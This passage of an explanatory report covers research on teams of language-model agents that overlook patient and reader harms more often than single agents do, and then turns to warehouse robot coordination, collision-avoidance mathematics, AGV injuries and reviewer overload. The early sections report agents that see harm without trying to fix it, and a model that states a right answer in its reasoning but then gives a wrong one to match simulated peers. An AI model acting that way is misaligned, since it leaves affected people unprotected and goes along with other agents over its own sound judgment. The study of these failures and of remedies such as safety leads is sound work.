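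Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, programs built by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than those built by a single agent, which means they missed 16 or 17 more cases. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

Simply giving more weight to the budget, which was also a legitimate goal, doesn't explain the Mythos Preview result. The best arrangement raised the team's score by 84 points, and no score can exceed 100%, so the ordinary team caught at most 16% of cases. An accurate program could have caught up to 50% without going over budget.

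### Which remedies worked

The researchers then changed how the teams worked and compared the results.

- **Group chat:** all nine agents could post messages and read one another's.
- **Review:** a coder couldn't finish a part until a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the manager had approved it. In a stricter version, reviewers also had to consider the safety of the whole system.
- **Shared responsibility:** the instructions made every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and told them to fix any problem they saw, whoever had caused it.
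- **Escalation:** coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do.
- **Safety document:** the manager wrote down safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work.
- **Designated safety lead:** the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file.

Review, shared responsibility and escalation did not reliably close the gap. The table shows how many percentage points the other arrangements added to the ordinary team's score, with the single agent for comparison.

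| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +54.2 | +15.9 | −2.8 | +0.3 | +6.3 |
| Safety document | +53.5 | +15.8 | +7.3 | +5.3 | +10.5 |
| Safety lead | +78.9 | +23.1 | +37.6 | +15.9 | −0.6 |
| Document and lead | +84.2 | +29.0 | +36.1 | +19.1 | +10.9 |
| Single agent | +59.5 | +35.7 | +34.8 | +0.9 | +4.7 |

Only a document and a lead together reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent. This combination also kept its advantage in the worst tenth of runs, which matters more for safety than the average. The lead alone did nearly as well on three models, but it fell short on Opus 4.7 and did not help Opus 4.1. With Mythos Preview, even a group chat closed about nine-tenths of the gap, so the most capable model may need less structure as long as its agents can talk to one another.

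Telling every coder to look after the entire system didn't work reliably, while making one agent responsible often did, as diffusion of responsibility would predict. If the ordinary team had done badly only because each coder was told to write one part, the broader instruction should have fixed the problem. Shared responsibility may also have failed because the coders worked at the same time, so one who finished early might have had no complete system to test.

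### Testing, discovering and fixing

To find out what the successful teams did differently, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcript of each run and check whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any discovered that the program was harming patients, and, if so, whether any tried to fix it. Any of a team's nine agents could have taken these steps, yet with Mythos Preview, ordinary teams tested the program and discovered the harm less often than single agents did, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they discovered it.

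The researchers then estimated how much these three behaviours could account for. They first calculated each arrangement's average gain over the ordinary team, allowing for differences between models. Then they added the three answers to the calculation and checked how much of the gain was left:

share accounted for = (original gain − remaining gain) / original gain

For the single agent, that is (24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1, or 84%.

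| | Original gain (points) | Remaining gain (points) | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The single agent's advantage falls from 24.1 points to 18.4 when the calculation includes testing, to 16.8 with discovery and to 3.9 with fixing. Attempts to fix the problem therefore account for most of the explained part of the advantage. Other things being equal, attempting a fix was associated with a score 36 points higher and discovering harm with a score 18 points lower, so discovering harm without trying to fix it did not help.

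The safety document seems to work differently. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program or discovered harm, but Srinivasan and colleagues think it made the agents more cautious when writing their own parts. That would explain why the document and the lead work well together.

The 84% is not proof that these behaviours caused the gap. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the differences between arrangements are causal, but the researchers only observed the testing and fixing. Something else, such as a better initial plan, could have led to both more testing and a better program. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its search even though it had to quote evidence for every "yes".

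### Weaker results for news and consulting

The case for a safety lead is much weaker on the news task, where agents had to build a program that recommended 50 articles. The safety goal was to include no more than 5% misinformation, and the business goal was to attract at least 5 million views. The test set had only 45 genuine articles, so any full list contained at least 10% misinformation and could not meet the safety goal.

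With Mythos Preview, teams scored 3 points below a single agent, compared with 12 to 17 points below for the other four models. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on sepsis and the smallest on news, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

Averaged across models, a safety lead improved the news score by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. The document improved it by 5.3 points, and the two together by 8.5, about two-thirds of the single agent's 12.4-point advantage. Testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 16% of that advantage, a share that was not statistically significant.

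One likely reason is that the agents rarely discovered the harm, so the lead couldn't fix it. On average, some agent discovered it in 27% of ordinary team runs on the sepsis task but in only 7% on the news task. With Mythos Preview, no ordinary team discovered it on the news task.

For the consulting tasks, Srinivasan and colleagues used an ethics lead that had authority over the team and stood outside the normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, teams with an ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent, and adding a safety document improved the result further. Opus 4.7 also showed some gaps between teams and single agents, and the other models showed smaller ones.

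The comparison left out runs that produced no proposal. In one group of single agents prompted to put business first, up to 124 of 150 runs were excluded because they had no score. If many of those runs were refusals, the comparison probably makes teams look better than they were.

### Could have prevented it, or would have

"Diffusion of responsibility" has another meaning in formal work on group decisions. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, call an agent responsible for an outcome if it could at some point have guaranteed a different one, whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffuse when two or more agents are responsible in this sense. Suppose the US Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the president could have signed it and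 Congress could have overridden the veto.

Naumov and Tao prove that a process can rule out diffusion of responsibility only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a process, however events unfold, one agent at some point gains the power to choose any outcome alone. With only two agents, one of them must have that power from the start. The proof assumes that agents act in turn and know every earlier move, so it doesn't cover simultaneous choices such as a secret ballot, which can avoid both diffusion and a dictator.

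Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe the opposite problem, a responsibility gap, in which no single agent could have guaranteed a different outcome. A small change can turn one problem into the other. Suppose a picker can safely handle four pods in ten minutes, and five robots each decide whether to bring one. If all five do, any of them could have prevented the overload by waiting, so responsibility is diffuse. If a sixth robot also brings a pod, none of them could have prevented the overload alone, because five pods would still have arrived if one robot had waited. Having the robots decide in turn wouldn't help if all six still came, because five pods would already be at the station when the last robot chose.

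A central fleet manager that can hold back any pod solves this problem in theory, and many warehouses already have one. But the picker can still be overloaded if the software has no instruction to hold pods back. The formal and behavioural accounts differ here, because Naumov and Tao ask who could have prevented an outcome, while Srinivasan and colleagues ask whether agents that would prevent a harm when working alone still do so in a team.

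The two accounts can even lead to different conclusions about whether appointing a safety lead works as a remedy. Other coders can still change files when there is a safety lead, so several agents may still have been able to prevent a missed sepsis case. By the formal definition, responsibility is then as diffuse as before, even though patients are safer. The behavioural result matters more to a human coworker during the shift, while the formal account is more useful afterwards for working out who could have acted.

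The psychological comparison also has limits. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) reports that people who failed to help in an emergency sometimes say they hadn't expected anyone else to help either. The agents in a team behave as if responsibility were diffuse, but the cause may be quite different from what stops people from helping.

### From patients and readers to coworkers

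None of the teams included people. The potential victims were patients, news readers or members of the public. One of Shen and colleagues' scenarios concerned employees, since the client wanted to cut staff and the underlying case was about racial discrimination at work, but those employees didn't work with the agents.

Someone inside the team can complain, slow down or reject work, which gives the agents information that a patient's record doesn't. But people also compensate for overload, which makes the team appear to be coping. A picker who hurries to clear six pods makes the station's figures look fine, and a reviewer who skims 40 code changes clears the queue. In the sepsis task, every training record included the right answer, so an agent that tested the program could count the patients it missed. A strained shoulder, by contrast, may take weeks to appear. The lead helped much less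 on the news task, where agents rarely discovered the harm, and strain is probably even harder to discover.

A safety lead for human coworkers would need something to measure, such as the time between reaches or the number of decisions waiting for each person. It would also need the authority to reduce output. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, the lead could edit any file, even if that made the program more expensive to run. An agent that could only make recommendations might be overruled, as Amazon's Project Soteria team was when senior leaders rejected proposals that threatened productivity.

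Warehouse software also differs from a team of language models. A conventional fleet manager optimises whatever its designers specify and doesn't make excuses or assume that someone else will act. Giving it a safety duty therefore means adding a constraint, perhaps a maximum number of pods per station in any ten minutes, which is hard to distinguish from a pace limit written into software. A separate lead would be more useful where several systems from different suppliers affect the same person and no single constraint covers their combined effect.

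The findings apply more directly to offices, where language-model agents pass work to human reviewers. Some teams at Anthropic have an agent whose only role is to decide which messages are worth people's attention and group them. This role is close to that of a safety lead for mental overload, though the company reports no measurements of its effect on workload.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and other companies' models could do better or worse. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models that simulated colleagues supported a wrong answer. With two simulated colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never switched to the wrong answer. But in Shen and colleagues' study, Claude models behaved worse in teams, while GPT models showed no consistent gap. A model that resists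 peer pressure evidently won't always behave well when it has only part of a task.

Shehata and Li measured accuracy, not safety, but their result suggests a weakness in relying on one lead. In some runs, the model reached the right answer in its reasoning but gave the wrong one to match its colleagues. A lead that found a hazard might likewise back down if the other agents insisted there was none.

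### Would people stop paying attention?

People may become less watchful if they believe an agent is looking after safety. A shift manager who used to walk the floor might stay at a screen, and a reviewer might approve code because the safety lead has already passed it. Hu and colleagues warn that overreliance on AI could lead to catastrophic failures. They also point out that a language model appointed to judge other models can share their biases, so it may miss the same mistakes the rest of the team makes.

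Supporters can reply that safety duties should be judged by how much the whole team catches. Suppose, with invented figures, that a manager working alone notices 80% of dangerous pile-ups and misses 20%. A safety agent that catches 70% leaves 30% for the manager. If the manager becomes complacent and notices only half of those, the team misses 15%, which is still an improvement. The agent would make things worse only if the manager noticed less than about 33% of the cases it left. The manager has less room for complacency if the agent tends to miss the cases that are hardest for people to notice.

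The benefit also depends on how vigilant people already were. A worker can see a robot coming and step aside, so a loss of attention could lead directly to an injury. That is a good reason to keep certified stops independent of any safety agent. Cumulative strain and overload are harder to notice, because nobody on the floor can see how much work the whole system is about to send. If a manager notices only 10% of such cases, an agent that catches 70% is a clear gain even if the manager stops looking.

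Hu and colleagues propose keeping people in charge of unusual cases and letting AI do the routine monitoring. This may be hard because someone who rarely intervenes gets little practice. Tomašev and colleagues add that designers need to establish how many agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. A safety lead should reduce that burden, but it will add to it if it sends the person a warning every few minutes.

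### An experiment that could settle it

The most useful experiment would put people to work with the same group of agents under four arrangements, in random order:

1. The agents have no safety duty towards the person.
2. The software has a fixed limit on how much work it can send.
3. A safety lead can advise the other agents but not overrule them.
4. A safety lead can hold back work or reassign it.

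The study could take place at a picking station or with office staff who review code. Researchers would record output, errors, the time between tasks and how tired people felt, and at the picking station they would also measure the load on the back and shoulders. They would need to follow people for weeks to learn anything about injuries, but a few shifts would be enough to show whether a lead changes the pace.

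If the fixed limit protected people as well as the lead with full authority did, employers could use that simpler rule and would have little reason to give agents duties of their own. The lead would be worth having if it did better than the limit when conditions changed, for example when a colleague went home sick or two systems sent work to the same person at once. Comparing the two kinds of lead would show whether authority matters as much for coworkers as it seemed to for sepsis patients.

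To test vigilance, the researchers could plant harmless faults that the safety lead deliberately ignored, such as a mislabelled bin or an obvious error in a code change, and count how many people noticed. If each person met one fault, detecting a fall in the share who notice from 80% to 65% would take about 140 people in each group. The researchers should tell only half of the participants with a lead that it exists, since people can only become complacent about a safeguard they believe is there.

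## Can collisions and congestion be prevented one robot at a time?

A safety lead is worth adding only if the other agents leave some danger unaddressed, and on a warehouse floor it isn't obvious that they do. If every robot reliably stops for people, no robot will run into anyone, however badly the fleet manager plans the routes. People who take this view would focus on each robot's sensors and brakes and treat traffic as an efficiency problem.

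Their opponents reply that stopping a robot moves the problem elsewhere, because the stopped robot blocks floor that other robots need. The others queue behind it or crowd into the next aisle, and eventually a person may have to walk in and restart it. On this view, coordination itself creates some hazards that better brakes won't remove.

### How a fleet manager keeps robots apart

On an Amazon storage floor, the pods stand in a grid with staffed workstations along its edge. One building may have more than ten such floors, according to *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (2024). This layout keeps pickers and robots apart most of the time, but the separation ends when someone has to go onto the floor to deal with a fault. Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommends separating pedestrians from vehicles wherever reasonably practicable, according to MHW Magazine's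 *Warehouse automation brings fresh safety challenges as collision risks persist*.

The fleet manager first turns orders into trips, combining requests that the same pod can serve, and assigns each trip to a robot. Some of its rules are greedy, meaning they take an acceptable option now without looking ahead. The restocking rules that Merschformann and colleagues describe are greedy in this way and check only limits such as whether the station and pod have room. A greedy rule can send several robots to the same corner of the floor because each trip looks sensible by itself.

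Next the software plans paths. It treats the floor as a network of points joined by permitted moves, and no two robots may be at the same point at the same time. In prioritised planning, the software assigns routes one robot at a time, and each new route has to avoid conflicts with the earlier ones. If robot A is already due to cross a junction at second 4 and robot B's shortest route reaches it at the same moment, B must wait a second or go round.

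Conflict-based search starts by giving every robot its best route, then looks for the first clash. If robots A and B would both be at a junction at second 4, it tries barring A from the junction at that time, then tries barring B instead, and pursues whichever gives the more efficient overall plan. Each clash can double the number of combinations, so ten clashes could produce 1,024. *DeepFleet* notes that methods like these often do well with simplified robots but struggle to scale when the model includes realistic motion and physical limits.

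Plans also go wrong when a robot slips or stops, so the software needs a way to keep robots apart as they move. In one of *DeepFleet*'s simulations, a robot reserves the points it is about to cross and waits if another robot already holds any of them. This prevents collisions between robots as long as the recorded positions are right. But a worker who steps onto the floor holds no reservation, so the planner will keep sending robots through that spot unless someone closes the area or the robots report the worker.

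Whether robots can report that they have stopped for a worker depends on the system. *From Simulation to Real-World Robotic Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (2018) describes one design in which central software sends a robot commands to go, turn, stop, pick up a pod or set it down, and the robot sends back its position, its orientation and any error. That robot could only report a stop for a worker as an error or as a position that no longer changes. Amazon says its Hercules robot takes overall direction from central planning software but makes key decisions about its own movement, and has a camera that distinguishes people from pods and other robots. The camera helps the robot avoid a person, but the fleet manager can redirect other robots only if it receives the information too.

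### Why an equal share fails with people

Robots can also avoid one another without a central plan. The best-known method, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, comes from Jur van den Berg and colleagues. Each robot observes a neighbour's position and velocity and works out the velocity obstacle, which is the set of relative velocities that would make the two collide within the next few seconds. If their current relative velocity falls inside the obstacle, the robot calculates the smallest change that would move it outside.

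*Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) explains that in the original method the two robots share that change equally. Each makes at least half of it and otherwise stays as close as possible to its preferred velocity. If both made the whole change, they might swerve too far, swing back and swerve again, like two people trying to pass in a corridor.

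Making only half of the avoidance movement is safe only if the other party makes the other half. Suppose a robot moving at 1.0 m/s and a worker walking at 1.6 m/s are heading straight for each other from 5.2 m apart, so they will meet in two seconds. Their centres must be at least 0.8 m apart for the bodies to clear, and the site adds a 0.4 m margin. They need to separate sideways at 0.6 m/s to be 1.2 m apart in those two seconds.

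| | Robot's sideways speed | Worker's sideways speed | Distance between centres as they pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes half the change | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 1.2 m |
| Robot makes half, worker doesn't react | 0.3 m/s | 0 | 0.6 m, so they collide |
| Robot makes the whole change | 0.6 m/s | 0 | 1.2 m |

A real robot would recalculate as it moved, which helps. After one second it has moved 0.3 m sideways and needs another 0.9 m in the second that remains, so it must move sideways 0.6 m/s faster. If it again makes half the change, it ends up 0.9 m from the worker, which avoids contact but uses up most of the margin. Recalculating more often would bring the final distance closer to 1.2 m, provided the robot can steer that fast. Most wheeled robots can't move directly sideways, and one in a narrow aisle may have no room to move aside.

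A robot that can't be sure how a worker will react has to plan to avoid a collision without relying on the worker to change course. Safety standards for robot arms already take this approach, since the protective separation distance allows for a person who keeps walking until the robot has stopped.

### Unequal shares

Control barrier functions offer a more flexible way to divide the work. A control barrier function is a quantity, h, that is positive while the situation is safe and falls to zero at the limit. With d for the distance between two agents and R for the smallest distance allowed, a common choice is:

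h = d² − R²

The rule lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

Here γ sets how abruptly the agents may brake near the limit. If the two are moving straight towards each other, the rule becomes a speed limit:

maximum closing speed = γ(d² − R²) / 2d

Suppose R is 1 m, γ is 2 per second, and a robot and a worker are 2 m apart. They may close at up to 1.5 m/s. If the worker walks at 1.3 m/s and the robot drives at 0.8 m/s, they are closing at 2.1 m/s and must reduce that by 0.6 m/s. The robot's share of the reduction is *a*, and the worker's is 1 − *a*. If *a* is 1/2, the robot slows to 0.5 m/s and relies on the worker to slow down too. If *a* is 1, the robot slows to 0.2 m/s and the worker can keep the same pace.

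Even the whole share is not always enough. When the gap is down to 1.5 m, the permitted closing speed is about 0.83 m/s, which is less than the worker's own walking speed, so the robot would have to back away at nearly 0.5 m/s. If another robot has stopped right behind it, the best it can do is stand still.

Remy and colleagues define responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from what it wanted to do. Let x be the robot's change of speed and y the worker's. The method minimises

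wx² + (1 − w)y²

while requiring x + y to be at least 0.6. The solution is x = 0.6(1 − w), so a weight of 0.25 gives the robot 0.45 and the worker 0.15. A lower weight means more responsibility, because it makes departing from the plan cheaper for that agent. This is a simplified version. The full one also lets the safety condition give way at a cost, which is acceptable because Remy and colleagues want to analyse how agents behave and not to guarantee safety.

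They then search for the weights that best reproduce what people did in recorded encounters. Cosner, Chen and colleagues had earlier learned such shares from real driving data in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023). The driver behind, for example, is generally more responsible for avoiding a collision than the driver in front. Cosner and colleagues prove that the group stays safe if the shares cover the whole duty and every agent fulfills its own.

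That second condition is hard to meet with people. Cosner and colleagues point out that nobody can assign social preferences to other drivers, and the same is true of warehouse workers. A programmer can give the worker a quarter of the duty, but the worker may be looking at a scanner and not do their share.

Learning from data how people and robots share responsibility for avoiding collisions can also put too much of it on people. If warehouse pickers habitually jump out of the way because waiting would slow them down, the data will show people taking most of the responsibility, and a robot that adopted those shares would rely on them to keep jumping. People's behavior around robots helps predict their movements, but it doesn't determine how much of the duty they should bear.

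### When safe pairs don't add up to a safe fleet

Even if a robot must assume the worst about a person, assuming the worst about everything that moves has drawbacks. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*. They simulated 10, 20 or 30 robots of five types crossing an area of about 11 by 11 metres, with 50 trials for each number of robots. Their method makes robots that can manoeuvre more easily do more of the avoiding. A robot counted as arriving if it reached its goal within 50 seconds.

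| Method | Arrived, 10 robots | Arrived, 20 robots | Arrived, 30 robots | Breaches of the safety distance per trial, 30 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares matched to ability | 97.4% | 94.7% | 89.6% | 5.1 |
| Worst case assumed for every neighbour | 33.4% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 1.4 |
| Steering by attraction and repulsion, no safety filter | 94.2% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 59.7 |

With 30 robots, the worst-case method brought almost the whole fleet to a standstill. It had fewer breaches of the safety distance than the method with matched shares, though robots that hardly move have fewer chances to get too close. The breaches under matched shares were less than 2 cm deep on average, and the safety distance included a margin, so many of them may not have been collisions.

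Robots in a fleet could share the work of avoiding each other but do all of it when they meet a person. How much this would slow the fleet depends on how often people are on the floor. Kim and colleagues included no people in their simulations or in their test with five real robots, so the slowdown can't be estimated from their results.

Their work also shows why safety between each pair of robots doesn't guarantee safety for the group. The proof holds only if every robot does its share and can always find a movement that satisfies all its duties at once. In dense traffic, a robot may not find one. For example, a robot with a neighbour on each side might be able to avoid either one by moving away from it, but not both.

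With 30 robots and equal shares, a robot had no permitted movement in 3.48% of its control steps. Matching shares to ability, and capping them at what each robot could physically do, reduced this to 1.92%. The rate was highest for robots that could only drive forwards, at 13.47% with equal shares and 6.62% with the full method.

When a robot has no permitted movement, Kim and colleagues make it brake as hard as it can. Supporters of certified machines can fairly say that their safety layer would do this anyway, so people remain protected and the fleet only loses time. The argument then depends on whether lost time is harmless.

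### From a stopped robot to a crowded aisle

A stopped robot blocks the floor it stands on, and each robot waiting behind it blocks another stretch of aisle. Robots can also deadlock. If four robots stand around a block of pods and each needs the spot that the next one occupies, none can move, although each is behaving safely. Either the software has to back one of them out or a person has to enter the robots' area.

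*DeepFleet* describes different causes of crowding on Amazon's two kinds of floor. On storage floors, the blocks of pods leave robots little room to pass one another. On sorting floors, where robots drop packages into chutes, sudden demand for one chute can draw too many robots to it.

Rerouting spreads robot traffic to other areas, including those where people are. Suppose three parallel aisles each carry six robots a minute. If one closes and its traffic divides evenly, the other two carry nine each. If a worker takes four seconds to cross one of these aisles and robots arrive at random, the chance that at least one arrives during the crossing rises from 33% to 45%. A robot that stops for the worker then blocks the second aisle, and more traffic moves to the third.

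More encounters between robots and people mean more risk, even if the robots' brakes stay just as reliable, because a sensor may miss someone at each encounter. A fleet manager that routes robots away from people therefore makes those people safer without any change to the robots. Amazon's work on predicting congestion could help workers in this way, although Amazon has not yet tested it for that purpose.

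### What Amazon's fleet models measure

*DeepFleet* tests four model designs on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that Amazon had kept out of training. Each model uses the recent state of a floor to predict how the robots will move over the next 60 seconds. Amazon hopes to use such models to forecast congestion, adjust routes and reschedule work before a jam forms.

The paper scores the predictions in two main ways. It compares each robot's predicted path, load and timing with what happened, and the predicted share of time lost to congestion with the true share. The best model on both position and congestion relies mainly on each robot's immediate surroundings. Its congestion error was 3.4%, so if robots lost 20% of their time, it would typically predict between 19.3% and 20.7%. The weakest model, which treats the floor as an image, had a congestion error of 187%.

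The best model was much less accurate about individual robots. Its predicted paths were on average 8.7 metres from the real ones, even after adjustment for timing differences. A fleet manager could use such a forecast to see that the north side will be busy in a minute, but not whether a robot will come down the aisle where someone is kneeling. The forecast might support a decision to send fewer robots to an area, but it couldn't replace the sensors on each robot.

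The paper doesn't measure how often robots encounter people, stop for them or request that someone clear a fault. Congestion delay covers only the time robots lose waiting for other robots, so it leaves out a robot's wait for a person but includes the wait of any robots stuck behind it. An engineer who looked only at congestion delay might conclude that people on the floor cause delay and miss that the delay puts them at risk.

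Adding people to the models might not be difficult. *DeepFleet* lists "occasional obstacles" among the things that affect how a fleet moves, and a worker on the floor would presumably count as one. One of the four models can also accept extra information such as no-go zones. Amazon could use this to mark where people are working and check whether a new routing plan sends more or fewer robots past them.

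### Failed picks that return to people

Coordination also determines who gets the work that robots can't finish. *Vulcan Pick* (Park, Kulick and colleagues) describes how Amazon's robotic picking station handles failed picks. If the robot can't find the item or a safe way to grip it, it abandons the pick and releases the pod. The warehouse software then reassigns the request to a station with a human picker, and a mobile robot has to carry the pod there.

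Between January and March 2025 the station received 6,561 requests.

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Item extracted | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Robot found no safe way to proceed | 1,270 | 19.4% |
| Robot tried to extract the item and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| Robot failed to open the elastic bands across the shelf | 93 | 1.4% |
| System fault | 41 | 0.6% |

In total, 1,871 requests ended without a successful pick. The station ran for about six hours each weekday, so it had roughly five failures an hour. Each failure could require an extra pod trip, though one trip can serve several requests, and some pods may have been going to a human picker anyway. Park and colleagues warn that these trips could cause congestion, but they don't measure it.

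Five trips an hour from one station would hardly matter on a floor with hundreds of robots, but trips from many such stations could. 具身志 (2026) reports in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* that Amazon's vice-president for robotics expects to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

Amazon reduces the wasted trips by checking photographs of the shelves in advance and sending unsuitable items straight to people. Before Amazon introduced this check, the robot found no way to pick the item in more than 60% of requests. The check reduces traffic, but human pickers get the difficult items either way.

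The reasons for the failures suggest that people are left with the awkward picks. In 8% of all requests the robot found no grip that avoided a collision, often because the item had its narrow side facing out. In another 7% the item was underneath or behind others. A person can usually deal with such items, but moving things aside takes time. If every pick counts the same toward the rate target, a picker who gets a growing share of difficult items will fall behind without working any more slowly. A fleet manager could count these transfers for each station and spread them out.

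### Two injuries

Two accidents in OSHA's records show how a danger can come from outside the robot's own safety functions.

On 24 May 2019 a woman was putting labels on pallets beside an automated guided vehicle. Someone had changed the vehicle's software so that an area it had previously excluded counted as "free". The vehicle set down a pallet of tiles where she was working and pinned her against another pallet. A coworker tried the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. She went to hospital with a dislocated and fractured hip. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* bases its account on OSHA accident record 116785.015.

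The second accident happened on 12 June 2021, when a man was working on one automated vehicle and another drove up and hit his leg with its forks. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* cites OSHA record 138450.015 as its source. RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview*, a copy of a severe injury report to OSHA, appears to describe the same accident, since the date and injury match. It adds that the first vehicle had stalled, that the accident happened at a factory in Grandview, Missouri, and that the man fractured his right shinbone.

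The 2019 accident involved only one vehicle, so it is evidence about the software that controls where vehicles may go, not about robots getting in one another's way. It is also evidence for better machines, because a working emergency stop might have reduced the injury, and a sensor covering the place where the pallet came down might have prevented it. But the danger began with an edit to a map, and the vehicle then carried out a task that its software allowed.

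The 2021 case fits the argument about coordination better. The stalled vehicle was harmless by itself, and the man was there because it had stopped. It is unknown why the second vehicle didn't detect him, or whether any central software had registered the stall. If the software had, it could have closed the area to other vehicles until he finished.

The fatal accident at the bottling plant that the Washington State FACE Program investigated also began when a vehicle stopped and a worker went to clear the obstruction. Three accidents can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a stop should not count as the end of a dangerous event if it regularly brings someone within reach of the machine or the next one to arrive.

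### Should fleet managers count as safety-related software?

If a fleet manager counted as safety-related, its maker would have to show that its safety-critical parts work reliably, and a site would have to check every change to those parts before robots ran again. The case for this is that the software controls which areas are open, how many robots pass a worker, and whether a second vehicle may approach a stalled one. A warehouse wouldn't let someone change a robot's braking distance without a check, and opening an occupied area to traffic can be just as dangerous.

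Opponents of certifying path planners have other objections besides cost. Planners are complicated, change often, and increasingly use learned models, which engineers can't verify as they would a brake. If engineers certified a planner, sites might rely on it and accept weaker sensors on the robots. Slow approval could also delay improvements that reduce congestion. Opponents would keep the fleet manager outside the safety system and require each robot to stop for a person even when the plan is wrong.

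These positions can be reconciled because only a small part of the software needs to be trustworthy. The planner could still propose any route, while a separate, much simpler program controlled which zones were open. A worker who went in to repair a robot would lock the zone. The program would then reject new reservations there and stop any robot already inside, and it would do the same if it lost contact with the lock. Only the worker could release the lock. Engineers can test such a program thoroughly because it doesn't have to forecast traffic or interpret camera images.

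This kind of zone lock would probably have helped in the 2021 accident, if the man had used it. In 2019 it would have helped only if the site had also required a check before anyone could reopen an excluded area. It would not affect the number of pods that reach a picker, which is a separate hazard.

How far to go beyond a lock depends on how often the robots' own sensors prevent an accident when the fleet software is wrong. A site could measure this by deliberately marking an occupied area as free, with a dummy in place of the worker, and recording whether each robot stops. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software makes this mistake ten times a year at each site and the robots fail to stop 1% of the time. Each site would average one accident every ten years, which a site manager might never see, but 300 sites would have 30 a year. If the robots failed to stop only once in 10,000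 mistakes, the 300 sites would have about one accident every three years, and the case for certifying more of the fleet software would be much weaker.

Accident records could also help if they included the fleet manager's log as well as the injury. Investigators could then separate cases in which a robot's own protection failed from cases in which it worked but the fleet software had sent a vehicle, or a person, to the wrong place. OSHA's short descriptions of the 2019 and 2021 accidents don't allow that. Sites should also count how often people go in to clear stopped robots, because a fleet's robots can stop every time they should while the number of those visits goes up.

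## How coordinated agents put pressure on people

A robot fleet can exhaust a picker who never goes near a stopped robot. Fairwork (2025), a research project on working conditions in the digital economy, quotes a British Amazon worker under the name Aleah, who said the robots made the job worse because they "don't give you a chance to breathe sometimes". Fairwork explains that she also works to a pace target set by an algorithm, which staff call "the rate". If the robots' timing exhausts her, Amazon could change when it releases the pods. If the target is the cause, new timing would help little and Amazon would have to lower the target.

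One worker's account isn't enough to tell the two apart. The Senate HELP Committee's findings on speed aren't enough either, because Amazon never tried the proposed gaps between pods.

### Why the person becomes the bottleneck

A company can add another agent in minutes, but the person who checks the agents' work doesn't get any faster. Four agents that each finish two items an hour send a reviewer eight items an hour. If the reviewer can handle ten, a fifth agent takes up the remaining capacity. Each agent still works at the same rate, so no one could see the problem by looking at a single agent's output.

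Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how quickly the margin matters. Let a be the number of items that arrive in an hour and s the number the person can handle:

average wait = a / (s × (s − a))

When agents send 8 items an hour, an item waits 8 / (10 × 2) = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, before the reviewer starts on it. When they send 9.5, it waits 9.5 / (10 × 0.5) = 1.9 hours, or 114 minutes. Output rises by 19%, but the wait is nearly five times as long, and the average number of items waiting goes from about 3 to 18.

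The wait grows this fast because reviewers fall behind whenever several items arrive close together or one is unusually hard, and they can catch up only in their spare time. That time shrinks from 12 minutes an hour at 8 items an hour to 3 minutes at 9.5.

In this simplest version of the model, one reviewer takes items in the order they arrive. Items arrive independently and at random, and each takes six minutes on average, though many are quick and a few take much longer. The agents never hold items back, and the queue can grow to any length. The results are long-run averages, so the average wait wouldn't reach 114 minutes in a day if the queue started empty every morning.

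The least realistic assumption is that the reviewer's speed never changes. If tiredness lowers it from 10 items an hour to 9.6, the average wait rises from 24 minutes to 31 when 8 items arrive an hour, and from 114 minutes to almost 10 hours when 9.5 arrive. A reviewer can also shorten the queue by skimming. At the higher arrival rate, spending 33 seconds less on each item raises the speed from 10 an hour to 11 and cuts the average wait from 114 minutes to 35. That is a strong temptation for someone whose manager watches the queue and can't easily see the quality of the reviews.

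An optimiser that counts only finished items will rank 9.5 an hour above 8, and 9.9 above 9.5, because each extra item raises its score and neither the wait nor the reviewer's loss of pauses lowers it. Merschformann and colleagues' warehouse simulation assumes the extreme case, in which a constant backlog of orders means the station always has more work.

### How much arrives, and how it is spaced

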